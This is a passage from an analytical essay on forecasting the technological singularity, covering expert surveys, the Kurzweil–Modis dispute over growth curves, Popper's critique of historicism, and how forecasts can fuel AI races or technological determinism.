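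The AI Impacts results are harder to explain away. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. Yet the same group of researchers put the two events 69 years apart, depending on how the question was worded. Their date for the first event also moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. This shift shows that the respondents took notice of ChatGPT and its successors, but it also suggests that the earlier date had very little basis.

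None of these medians can be scored yet, and they are best read as a record of opinion. They vary so widely that anyone who cites one survey as the expert view of when AGI will arrive could have cited another with a date decades earlier or later.

### The sceptics' mistakes

Sceptical forecasts are harder to score, because people who doubt that something will happen seldom give a date. Sceptics who have made specific predictions have often been wrong too.

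Around 2014, Naam told Popular Science that AI was not moving towards general intelligence "in any way". He said researchers were only building better specialised systems, and pointed out that IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion could not play chess. This was a fair description of the systems of the time, but it failed as a forecast within a decade, when a single language model could write code, translate, answer legal questions and play some chess.

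The physicist Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, underestimated future growth, the opposite of von Foerster's error. In *The End of the Internet Rush* (2005), he fitted S-curves to the number of internet users and concluded that the years of rapid growth were over. The internet had about a billion users then and about six billion twenty years later. Growth did slow in rich countries, where most people were already online. But cheap smartphones brought billions of people elsewhere online, which a curve fitted to the early users could not predict.

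Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of them by June 2022, and it solved 50.3 per cent. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected the best model to score 57.1 per cent, and it scored 67.5 per cent.

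Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since warned that recent benchmark results suggest its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

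These misses are all in the same direction, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But they are not quite independent, because a few advances in training language models raised scores on many tests at once. They also concern tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. The same forecasters might be too optimistic about other kinds of tasks.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has given sceptics a better model to follow, because his predictions can be proved wrong, unlike most doubts about the singularity. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, reaching as far as 2050. He began grading them annually with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He predicted, for example, that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, which an engineer could disprove by building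 one sooner.

### From capabilities to a singularity

Someone who correctly forecasts what AI will be able to do shows some understanding of how the technology develops. But a singularity also requires that these abilities speed up AI research and that the result is a break in human history. Kurzweil predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue did nothing to speed up the design of its successor. A computer might likewise pass his strict Turing test in 2029 without making a singularity in 2045 any more likely, if talking like a person turns out to help little in improving AI.

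A correct forecast is also weaker evidence for a view when rival views predicted the same thing. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who expects decades of steady automation might both have forecast an AI gold medal in mathematics, so that result doesn't favor either view. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between people's accuracy on the questions that had been settled and their views on long-term risks to humanity. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to whose predictions to believe about what comes afterwards.

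The record weakens one argument against a singularity, that it must be far off because capable machines are far off. Naam relied on a similar argument in 2014. He now argues that the research loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. This newer argument doesn't depend on capable machines being far off, and no benchmark score refutes it.

A better test would be a forecast about the self-improvement loop itself, such as the one in *AI 2027*, which predicts that superintelligence will arrive nine months after AI matches the best programmers. If AI reaches that level but superintelligence has not followed several years later, the predicted intelligence explosion will have failed to occur, even though the programming forecast was right.

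## Can singularity scenarios predict anything?

*AI 2027* contains a prediction that people will be able to check. Many singularity scenarios don't, because a scenario is only a coherent account of how the future might go. Its writer may want readers to believe it will happen, to believe it will happen under certain conditions, to prepare in case it happens, or just to think an idea through. Different evidence counts against each of these claims.

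| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | A singularity will occur around 2045 | The year passes without one |
| Conditional forecast | If machines do all AI research and the returns are high enough, progress will explode | The conditions hold and progress does not explode |
| Possibility worth preparing for | People may lose control of a superintelligence | It cannot happen, or preparing costs more than it is likely to save |
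| Thought experiment | A machine turns everything into paperclips | The story contradicts itself or misses the point it should illustrate |

People often switch from one kind of claim to another without saying so. Von Foerster's doomsday forecast described what would follow if population kept growing as it had, but it is famous for its date. Conversely, a forecaster who announces a year and later says he only meant to warn people has replaced a failed claim with one that is much harder to refute.

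The main evidence on dated forecasts is the record of earlier ones, which is poor for broad events such as human-level AI. Expert surveys are less informative than they appear. Bostrom used surveys in *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of the people approached for the later survey replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. People who think AGI is a fantasy have little reason to attend such conferences or answer the survey.

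A thought experiment can make its point with an unlikely scenario, but it is not evidence that the scenario will happen. The blogger Christian Perone quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that being able to visualise a future is no reason to expect it. The paperclip machine shows that a highly intelligent machine could pursue a worthless goal, but not that anyone will build one.

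### Kurzweil, Modis and the missing ceiling

Kurzweil's dates depend on extending growth curves, and his longest-running dispute is with Modis, who thinks he has chosen the wrong kind of curve. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and grows exponentially, and compare it with an S-curve that starts in almost the same place but has a ceiling K. When the exponential has reached E, the S-curve has reached:

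E / (1 + E/K)

| Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 9,901 |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve is 1 per cent below the exponential when the exponential reaches 10, 9 per cent below at 100 and half as high at 1,000. If the exponential starts from 1 and doubles every two years, it takes about 13 years to reach 100 and 20 to reach 1,000. For most of that time, a forecaster with slightly inaccurate data could not tell the two curves apart. Even data that ruled out a ceiling of 1,000 would not rule out a ceiling of a million. A good exponential fit therefore shows that any ceiling is still some way off, but not how far.

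Modis (2012) argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that any trend that already matters to society but still looks exponential can grow only by another factor of seven to ten. He thought most people would notice the difference between an exponential and an S-curve once the exponential was 15 per cent higher, which happens at 13 per cent of the S-curve's ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below that level. He also assumed that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches about 10 per cent of its ceiling. In an earlier summary, *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) wrote that he could think of no growth process that would be particularly worrying with so little growth left.

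The 13 per cent follows mathematically if we accept the 15 per cent, but the 10 per cent is only a guess. Modis's own examples fit it poorly. By his account, cars had replaced nearly all horses for personal transport by the early 1930s, when total American oil production was at 7 per cent of its eventual ceiling. Computing does not fit it at all. Personal computers had changed office work by 2000, when a leading processor had about 42 million transistors, less than a thousandth of the number on the best chips of 2022.

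Vinge gave the best short reply to Modis, in a comment that the editors printed after the chapter. Vinge thought the outcome depends on how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. If superhuman AI needed only three times today's computing power, a sevenfold increase would be enough. A ceiling on progress prevents a singularity only if it is below the level a singularity requires, and fitting a curve doesn't show where that level is.

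In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil denied making the claim that Modis attacked. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says his law concerns basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, which keep improving when one technology replaces another. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors took over. On this view, most of Modis's examples, including car accidents, AIDS deaths and economic output, are irrelevant because they don't measure information technology. Kurzweil also estimated from the physics of computation that a trillions-fold improvement is still possible, which would allow at least 40 more doublings.

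Modis had anticipated the point about successive technologies. He argued that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling, and that slow periods separate the steps. Italy's railways, for example, spread in three waves. Kurzweil dismissed this as irrelevant because the price of computing had fallen smoothly for over a century. He has the better case on computing so far, but neither man has shown what will happen next. People may not invent the technologies needed for 40 more doublings, even though there is room for them, and the history of Italian railways is little help in predicting when computing will level off.

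S-curves also have a mixed record as forecasting tools. Using data up to 1988, Modis predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 per cent of all American deaths. Figures for the next ten years matched his prediction, although many people had expected something far worse. His internet forecast was less accurate, even for the United States, where he expected use to level off at 72 per cent of the population and Fisher and Severini now put it at about 92 per cent. His two fits to world population disagree even more because they start at different dates. The fit from 1900 levels off below 10 billion, while the fit from the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, give or take 75 per cent.

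### Twenty-eight milestones

Kurzweil and Modis also disagree about data that Modis collected and Kurzweil used in his book. Modis gathered 302 dates from timelines of evolution and history and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means more change. He fitted two curves to the results and used each to predict the dates of the next five milestones.

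| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Here the change per milestone grows exponentially, so each gap is a little less than half the one before, and the dates converge on a single point, as in hyperbolic growth. By 2022 milestones should have been arriving every six days, and within another year the amount of change should have become infinite. That forecast has failed, since nobody could list sixty events a year as important as the invention of agriculture.

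The failure doesn't show that the S-curve is right, because the S-curve's first date is still seven years away. If historians treat the language models of 2022 as the next milestone, the exponential will have been 13 years too early and the S-curve 11 years too late. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) repeats the exercise with 27 milestones, and the two curves again give different dates.

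The data are too weak to settle the matter. Modis admits that he had to supply the dates for one timeline himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He also asks whether the acceleration might be an illusion, because people remember more events from the recent past. For example, someone once told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. If recent milestones matter less than older ones, the assumption that all milestones are equally important fails, and much of the acceleration may disappear.

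A curve can fit the data closely and still have these problems. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, finds that a mathematical formula describes Kurzweil's list of events almost perfectly. But contributors to the 2020 volume that Korotayev co-edited disagreed about what such curves imply. Harper's *Fresh Look at the Global History* (2020) reports that one contributor accepted the general hyperbolic pattern, questioned how it behaves near the end, and arrived at a singularity in the year 3930. Modis's chapter in the 2020 volume called forecasting a singularity "pure speculation".

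### Forecasting the unforeseeable

It is possible to forecast when a singularity will arrive without forecasting what follows, just as an astronomer can calculate when a probe will cross a black hole's event horizon without knowing what it will encounter inside. Limiting the forecast in this way removes much of the apparent contradiction in predicting an event that is supposed to make forecasts fail.

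Kurzweil goes further and describes the world after the singularity in some detail. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he says that seeing past the event horizon is difficult but not impossible. This makes his position consistent, but the singularity then differs only in degree from earlier upheavals, since people in 1750 would also have found it difficult to foresee an industrial society.

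If nobody can predict anything about life after the singularity, then nobody can promise abundance or warn of extinction. No later event could prove this claim of unpredictability wrong, but it can be tested beforehand, because forecasts should start to fail over shorter and shorter periods as the singularity approaches.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. By the same reasoning, anyone who could describe the decisive invention in AI would already have invented much of it. The argument may not rule out forecasting the pace of progress, however. The semiconductor industry forecast the number of transistors on a chip for decades without knowing every method that engineers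 would use to fit them on.

Popper also distinguished prophecy from technological prediction. A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, because people can do nothing to prevent the typhoon. A statement of how to build a shelter that will survive one is a technological prediction. Popper accepted long-range prophecy in astronomy, because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. He thought human history was neither isolated nor repetitive, and he called the belief that it follows laws from which people can foretell its course "historicism".

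The philosopher Mark Silcox applies this distinction to speculation about the singularity in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, placing it on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. The singularity would be a product of human ingenuity, like the shelter, but it would also expose permanent limits on human understanding that no design could overcome. Silcox concludes, partly from science fiction about superior machines, that people should be even more sceptical than Popper was about their ability to understand their own history.

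The systems theorist Graeme Snooks makes the harsher charge that the singularity is a metaphysical construct of historicism. Yet, according to Harper's summary of Snooks's chapter in the 2020 volume, Snooks offers his own model, in which history's true long-run trend is exponential rather than hyperbolic. Popper's objection to historicism would presumably apply to this model too.

Popper argued that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only while the conditions that cause it last. His example was population growth, which can continue for centuries and then change within a decade, as world population growth did soon after von Foerster's paper. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend, because new technologies might stop arriving in time to sustain it. A forecaster who explained why the next technology was likely to arrive would be much closer to Popper's engineer, who predicts what a shelter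 needs to withstand a typhoon, than to his prophet, who predicts the typhoon.

### Fisher and Severini's three questions

If curves cannot settle the dispute, engineering might. Fisher and Severini doubt that it can. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, and they argue that the two groups disagree mainly about three questions that have no technical answer:

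- Can intelligence exist without biology, and could people recognise it?
- How far ahead, and how far back in history, should anyone look when making predictions about technology?
- Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

Kurzweil and Modis both think that curves covering billions of years can reveal the future, and their unending quarrel is only about which curve to use. The economist Daron Acemoglu rejects that approach, so no new chip or model would change his mind about Kurzweil's method. He limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Temperament also influences people's views of AI. Hinton attributed his fear of it partly to being "mildly depressed".

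Fisher and Severini make the third question more precise by comparing how fast innovations and bottlenecks grow. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and a singularity follows.

They go too far in treating all three questions as beyond scientific proof. Economists have begun to measure the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, and their estimates of the return to research are uncertain but not subjective. The first question also matters less than it seems, since an intelligence explosion does not depend on whether the machines understand anything. The best argument for their view is that all measurements come from the present, and someone must still decide how far into the future to extend them. Better data will narrow disagreement over that choice but probably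 won't end it.

### The case for scenarios

The best defence of singularity scenarios is that people can test a conditional argument one premise at a time. Cunningham and colleagues did this by splitting the AI research loop into three links and estimating each one. If their conclusion turns out to be wrong, later researchers can find out which link they misjudged, whereas a failed prediction of a date doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

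Conditional forecasts can also be too hard to prove wrong. Chalmers's is, because it applies only if there are no defeaters. Such forecasts are more useful when their conditions are few, specific and have some chance of being met. For example, the forecast "If AI does nine-tenths of the work at a leading company, its models will improve five times as fast" could be proved wrong within a few years.

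People can also prepare for an event they don't expect. Regulators, for example, don't have to forecast a severe recession to test whether banks would survive one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, and that some precaution would prevent a fifth of such disasters. The precaution is then worth up to $2 billion, even though the disaster is unlikely. If the chance is one in 100,000, the same precaution is worth only $2 million. Deciding how much to spend on preparation therefore still requires a rough estimate of the probability, which is a less demanding kind of forecasting.

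Some preparations are worthwhile on almost any estimate of how likely a singularity is. Bohan's *Threshold 9 Big History as a Roadmap for the Future* argues that even if a singularity never occurs, society will be disrupted enough to justify a common framework for imagining possible futures. A sceptic could answer that people should then study only disruption, but an extreme case such as the singularity can reveal weaknesses that a mild one hides, such as the slowness of public consultations.

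A vivid scenario can mislead because it seems more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable, since one more thing has to happen as described. Planners who prepare for one detailed story may be ready for its particular threats and dates but unprepared for anything else, so it's safer to look for measures that would help in several scenarios. Forecasts can also help bring about what they describe by changing what people do.

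### Has it already happened?

In 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies said that the singularity had arrived or was close. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity" in May. Elon Musk of xAI later declared that the singularity had arrived, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same a few weeks after Musk. All three companies benefit if investors believe AI is improving extraordinarily fast, though that does not make the claims wrong.

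The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that none of them had defined their terms. He sees no age of abundance, and no technology beyond human control, since people could still switch the systems off. He also points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. He doubts there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity, and is confident it won't come this decade.

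Nick Bostrom is more cautious. He compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where everything seems normal to someone crossing the horizon, so people may never know exactly when the singularity happened. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thinks current AI cannot keep learning from experience, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

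Bostrom's comparison omits that someone falling into a black hole could know when they crossed the horizon, because physicists can calculate its position from the black hole's mass. No theory of AI lets anyone calculate a corresponding threshold. Without one, neither Altman's confidence nor the fact that life seems normal is evidence about whether his claim is true.

By Eden's definition, which requires acceleration, superintelligence and a break in human history, the singularity had not arrived in 2026. METR found good evidence of acceleration at one company, but no system greatly exceeded the best human minds in nearly every field, and neither the productivity figures nor most firms' own reports showed a break. Hassabis's claim is harder to judge, because "foothills" could describe the last few months before a singularity or the last few decades.

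Marcus's evidence is also uneven. Companies that rehire staff show that AI cannot yet do some ordinary jobs, but AI research could accelerate even if customer service never does. Whether people can still switch AI off is more relevant, since losing that ability would be a real break in history. But an intelligence explosion could begin while people can still stop it, so the ability to switch AI off is a test of human control rather than the speed of progress.

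### What would change the odds

A more useful argument would start from observations that both sides had agreed on in advance. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, treats the singularity as fundamentally a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow, which is a good starting point. The markers below focus on whether progress keeps speeding up and whether its effects spread.

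| What to watch | More confidence in a singularity | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for equal gains in AI, allowing for extra chips and staff | Each gain takes less time than the last | The times stop shrinking |
| Research that AI both chooses and carries out | Experts who don't know its origin rate it as highly as the best human work | Experts keep rejecting it as AI takes over more of the engineering |
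| Research effort added by each gain in AI's ability | Enough to sustain the loop without more chips or people | Too little, even as models improve |
| The years after AI matches the best programmers | Superintelligence, or a steep acceleration, follows quickly | Progress continues at its usual pace |
| Productivity across the economy | Growth rises for several years in a row | Growth stays near its old rate although most firms use AI heavily |
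| Short-range forecasts about AI and society | Errors keep growing | Forecasters remain about as accurate as before |

If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a singularity within twenty years, Bayes' rule says they should raise it to 25 per cent after seeing evidence that is three times as likely if one is coming as it would be otherwise. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 50 per cent. In practice, the second piece should count for less, because one good AI model could improve several indicators at once.

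The first and third markers are the most informative, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect steady automation disagree about them. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check, since AI companies hold the data. Productivity figures are public, but they lag behind events. An intelligence explosion inside one company might be over before it appeared in the national accounts, so flat productivity is stronger evidence against an economic singularity than against an acceleration of AI research.

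Each marker also needs a threshold and a date, set before anyone collects the data. To avoid repeating the argument over Anthropic's twofold acceleration, a rule might require the acceleration to exceed twofold by several methods of measurement for a full year, and to be higher at the end of that year than at the beginning. The last condition matters most, because a single jump to a faster pace could be a growth spurt that soon ends.

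The forecasting marker is the closest to the definition of a singularity as a point where ordinary expectations fail. Forecasting tournaments could include similar questions every year about AI, employment, prices and elections, and record how far wrong people were after six months and after two years. If the errors grew only for AI benchmarks, AI would be surprising people without transforming much else. Growing errors in every subject would be more serious, but a war or a pandemic could also cause them, so researchers would have to trace the errors to AI before counting them as evidence.

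## Do singularity scenarios encourage technological determinism?

Forecasts of a singularity can influence the events they describe. People who believe that nobody can stop superintelligence may invest in it, hurry to build it first, or give up trying to regulate it. Critics say singularity writers encourage this attitude. Historians call it technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mainly adapts to it. The criticism is fair for some of these writers, but others attached conditions to their forecasts that their readers have ignored.

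### Hard and soft determinism

Technological determinism combines a claim about where technology comes from with a claim about what it does to society. A person can accept one without the other. They might think, for example, that engineers were bound to invent the car, but that suburbs spread because governments built roads and subsidised mortgages.

The modern debate goes back to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist (quoted by Smith 1994, in *Does Technology Drive History?*). The economist Robert Heilbroner revived the debate in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" He argued that inventions arrive in a rough order, because nobody could build a steam-mill before people had learned to work metal precisely. He also pointed out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same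 time. But he thought technology drives society most strongly when capitalism has set off rapid technical change and the institutions that might guide it are still weak. If so, determinism could be roughly true in some periods and false in others.

Historians distinguish between "hard" (or strong) and "soft" (or weak) determinism. In the hard version, technology itself has the power to change society. Conley, in *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, summarises the soft version as the view that technology is one part of a social, economic, political and cultural setting. Aberystwyth University adds that the soft version leaves somewhat more room for human control and cultural differences. A hard determinist would expect a singularity whatever people decide, so trying to prevent it would be pointless. A soft determinist might think strong pressures make one likely, but that laws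 and institutions could still delay or prevent it.

The historian Leo Marx thought ordinary language makes people more deterministic than they realise. The New Atlantis quotes his example of a sentence in which the cotton-picking machine transforms southern agriculture and sends Black farm workers to northern cities. The sentence leaves out the landowners who bought the machines and no longer wanted the workers. The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011) quotes his warning that belief in technology as the main force shaping the future relieves citizens of difficult decisions and makes them feel more politically powerless. A headline such as "AI will eliminate office jobs" also leaves out the employers who would decide whom to dismiss. But the wording alone is weak evidence of what its author believes, since people also use it as shorthand.

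### What the singularity writers claimed

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine was likely but not inevitable. He was certain only that an intelligence explosion would follow if people built one. His advice to build one early would have made little sense if he had thought people had no choice.

Vinge went much further. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 he was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen. By 1993 he had an argument that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world was terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.

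Vinge's argument is deterministic, but it treats human rivalry, rather than machinery, as unchangeable. It is also conditional, since he accepted that a singularity might be impossible. He called it "an inevitable consequence" of competition and technical possibility, but immediately added that people are "the initiators" and compared them to the small disturbance that sets off an avalanche. He thought people could influence how it began, and so perhaps how much harm it did, but could not prevent it.

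History supports Vinge's premise only in part. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, as he would have predicted. But governments have largely kept their agreement to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and although scientists have cloned monkeys, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. A ban is easier to enforce when cheating is hard to hide or brings little profit. Cheating on an AI ban could be very profitable, but at present it would also require huge data centres and advanced chips from a handful of suppliers. That would be much harder to hide than a biology laboratory, at least until better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. Vinge gives good reasons to expect a ban to be difficult, but he doesn't show that it must fail.

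Kurzweil made the most direct claims of inevitability. When an interviewer asked whether he doubted that a superior intelligence would emerge within a few decades, Kurzweil (1999), in *Man and Machine Become One*, answered, "No. It's inevitable." Fisher and Severini also quote him calling the singularity humanity's "destiny". But Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, insists that he bases his forecasts on growth curves and uses words like "destiny" only to describe where evolution is heading. He names economic competition as the main force behind the growth.

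Kurzweil illustrates this with his own speech-recognition company. It could sell the previous version of its software for only about a quarter of the current version's price, and could not give away the version before that. The three surviving competitors stayed very close in quality, while a company that fell behind went out of business. When Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, raised the possibility that progress was not inevitable, he replied that stopping it would mean repealing capitalism.

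This explanation weakens the case for inevitability. If machines become more intelligent because customers pay more for better ones, the pace depends partly on taxes, patents, liability and safety laws. Drug companies compete too, but they generally cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Kurzweil himself supports what he calls "fine grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement not to build tiny machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. He opposes giving up whole fields because he thinks less responsible people would continue the research underground. He also told Zacks that the story of the twenty-first century had not been written and that people had a responsibility to guide technology. He was a hard determinist about the arrival of superhuman intelligence but not about what it would do.

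Bostrom is more cautious. According to Fisher and Severini, he set two conditions in 2009: present trends in technology must continue, and superintelligence must be feasible. He thought both likely but neither guaranteed. In the same essay he conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology makes possible. This conjecture leaves the timing and order open, although it sounds deterministic. Bostrom has long argued that people should use this freedom to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Chalmers left still more open, since a decision not to build the next machine is one of his defeaters.

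Others have made these claims sound more certain or read later ideas into earlier ones. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan writes that von Neumann spoke of machines that improve their own design. Grba (2025) reports in *Insidious Imaginaries* that von Neumann considered and rejected the idea of runaway AI. Ulam's recollection supports neither account, because it mentions only accelerating progress.

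Company leaders have often been less careful than the philosophers. Fisher and Severini quote Altman, who in 2021 described a coming future as "unstoppable". They argue that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, treats technology as a single force following its own logic, though he also discusses ordinary causes such as demand and costs.

However, belief in an intelligence explosion does not have to lead to fatalism. In 2023 Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to hasten superhuman AI, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs because he expected a superintelligence to kill everyone. He believed the danger was close but that governments could prevent it.

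### How a forecast can help to fulfil itself

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, its customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The customers made the rumour true by acting on it.

O'Sullivan, a digital humanities scholar in Ireland, thinks something similar is happening with AGI. Investors fund AI companies because AGI seems near, and researchers join them because the future seems to be there. Governments hold back from regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Each company can cite its rivals as a reason to hurry, and other kinds of AI research lose money and staff. People take the resulting progress as proof that the prediction was right. O'Sullivan calls this the "manufacture of inevitability". Fisher and Severini similarly argue that if AGI becomes inevitable,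 it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Kurzweil described part of this mechanism himself in a 2001 essay, where he half-jokingly promised readers $40 trillion. He estimated that share prices would triple if everyone accepted his view of exponential growth, adding that amount to a stock market then worth about $20 trillion. He expected prices to rise gradually as the view spread over the next several years. Optimism can raise share prices for a time, but it cannot make companies profitable, and the main index of large American companies instead fell by about 40 per cent between the start of 2001 and October 2002.

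A forecast can also influence an outcome without being accurate. Let b be the probability that people on average give to AGI arriving by some date, and let p be the real probability, given the investment that their belief attracts. Suppose that:

p = 0.1 + 0.6b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that if people think AGI has an 80 per cent chance, their investment raises the real chance to 58 per cent. If they think it has a 10 per cent chance, the real chance is 16 per cent. Only a belief of 25 per cent matches the chance it produces. An exaggerated forecast can therefore make AGI more likely and still be exaggerated.

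In 1982, for example, the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and understand language. The United States and Britain, afraid of falling behind, started large programmes of their own. The forecast of such computers attracted money and set off a race, but none of the programmes came close to the original goal, because researchers did not know how to reach it.

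Belief matters in a different way when the technology is feasible and companies have to decide whether to race for it. The table shows how much each combination of choices is worth to one company, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

This company would most like both companies to pause, perhaps because it fears an accident. But if its rival is going to race, it would rather race too. With these numbers, pausing is better only if the company thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one in three. If enough people say that someone will build superintelligence anyway, they may push that estimate above one in three, and both companies will race even though both would have preferred to pause.

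If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so changing its beliefs about the rival won't stop it. Racing would have to carry a penalty worth more than 4 for pausing to be the better choice whether the rival races or pauses. O'Sullivan's argument is most convincing when racing alone is worth 8, because the belief itself causes the race, while Vinge's fits the case where it is worth 12 and the advantage of winning is enough to cause one.

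### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a technology forecast that became a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps listing the equipment and materials that each new generation of chips would need, and when. Suppliers used them to get their parts of the process ready at the same time. A chip maker that planned for slower progress could expect its rivals to overtake it. Moore later said his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

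Kurzweil considered this explanation in 2001. He quoted Randy Isaac, a senior scientist at IBM, who described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thought there was a deeper cause. He had plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every two years between 1950 and 1966. Most of this growth came before Moore had made any forecast.

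He is right that an industry target cannot explain progress that preceded it. The target probably did more to make progress regular than to start it. Unlike a law of nature, the trend also depended on the industry's willingness to pay for ever more researchers, which lasted because smaller transistors kept bringing in money.

Targets could not overcome physical limits either. In 2000 Intel expected processors to run at about 10 gigahertz by 2011, but overheating kept most desktop processors below 4 gigahertz for years. The industry wanted faster clocks as much as it wanted smaller transistors, but only smaller transistors were still practical.

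A singularity would be much harder to turn into a target. The chip roadmaps set measurable goals a few years ahead, and engineers usually had some idea of how to meet them. AGI has no agreed definition, and nobody knows which steps are missing. AI companies can plan for a larger data centre or a higher benchmark score, and a forecast may well help them achieve it, but the forecast cannot ensure that these gains lead to superintelligence.

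### Religious and ideological critiques

Some critics think people believe in the singularity for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both describe a flawed present world, the approach of a perfect one, and purified new bodies for the people who will live in it. In the AI version, people enter the new world by uploading their minds, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees that it will come.

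That guarantee connects Geraci's criticism with determinism, and Kurzweil's writing provides ample support for the criticism. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that the purpose of life is to evolve, that evolution moves "inexorably" towards people's conception of God without ever reaching it, and that the singularity is the goal of civilisation. Anyone who believes this has a reason to welcome the singularity as well as to expect it.

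In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, singularitarianism, whose members expect a singularity and think they should act to make it go well, and effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. They argue that these movements' ideas drive the pursuit of AGI and descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They would prefer researchers to build systems for specific purposes, because engineers can define and test such systems.

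Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, makes a related criticism of Bostrom that explains how an ideology might discourage people from slowing down. In a 2002 essay, Bostrom defined existential risk so broadly that it includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By this definition, a civilisation that lived sustainably and fairly for a very long time without much further progress could count as a catastrophe alongside a nuclear holocaust. Someone who accepts this definition may think people must develop advanced technology, even if they could choose not to. This is a moral demand rather than a prediction, but it may have much the same effect on policy. The demand still allows for delay, since a ten-year pause would hardly matter to someone concerned with millions of years.

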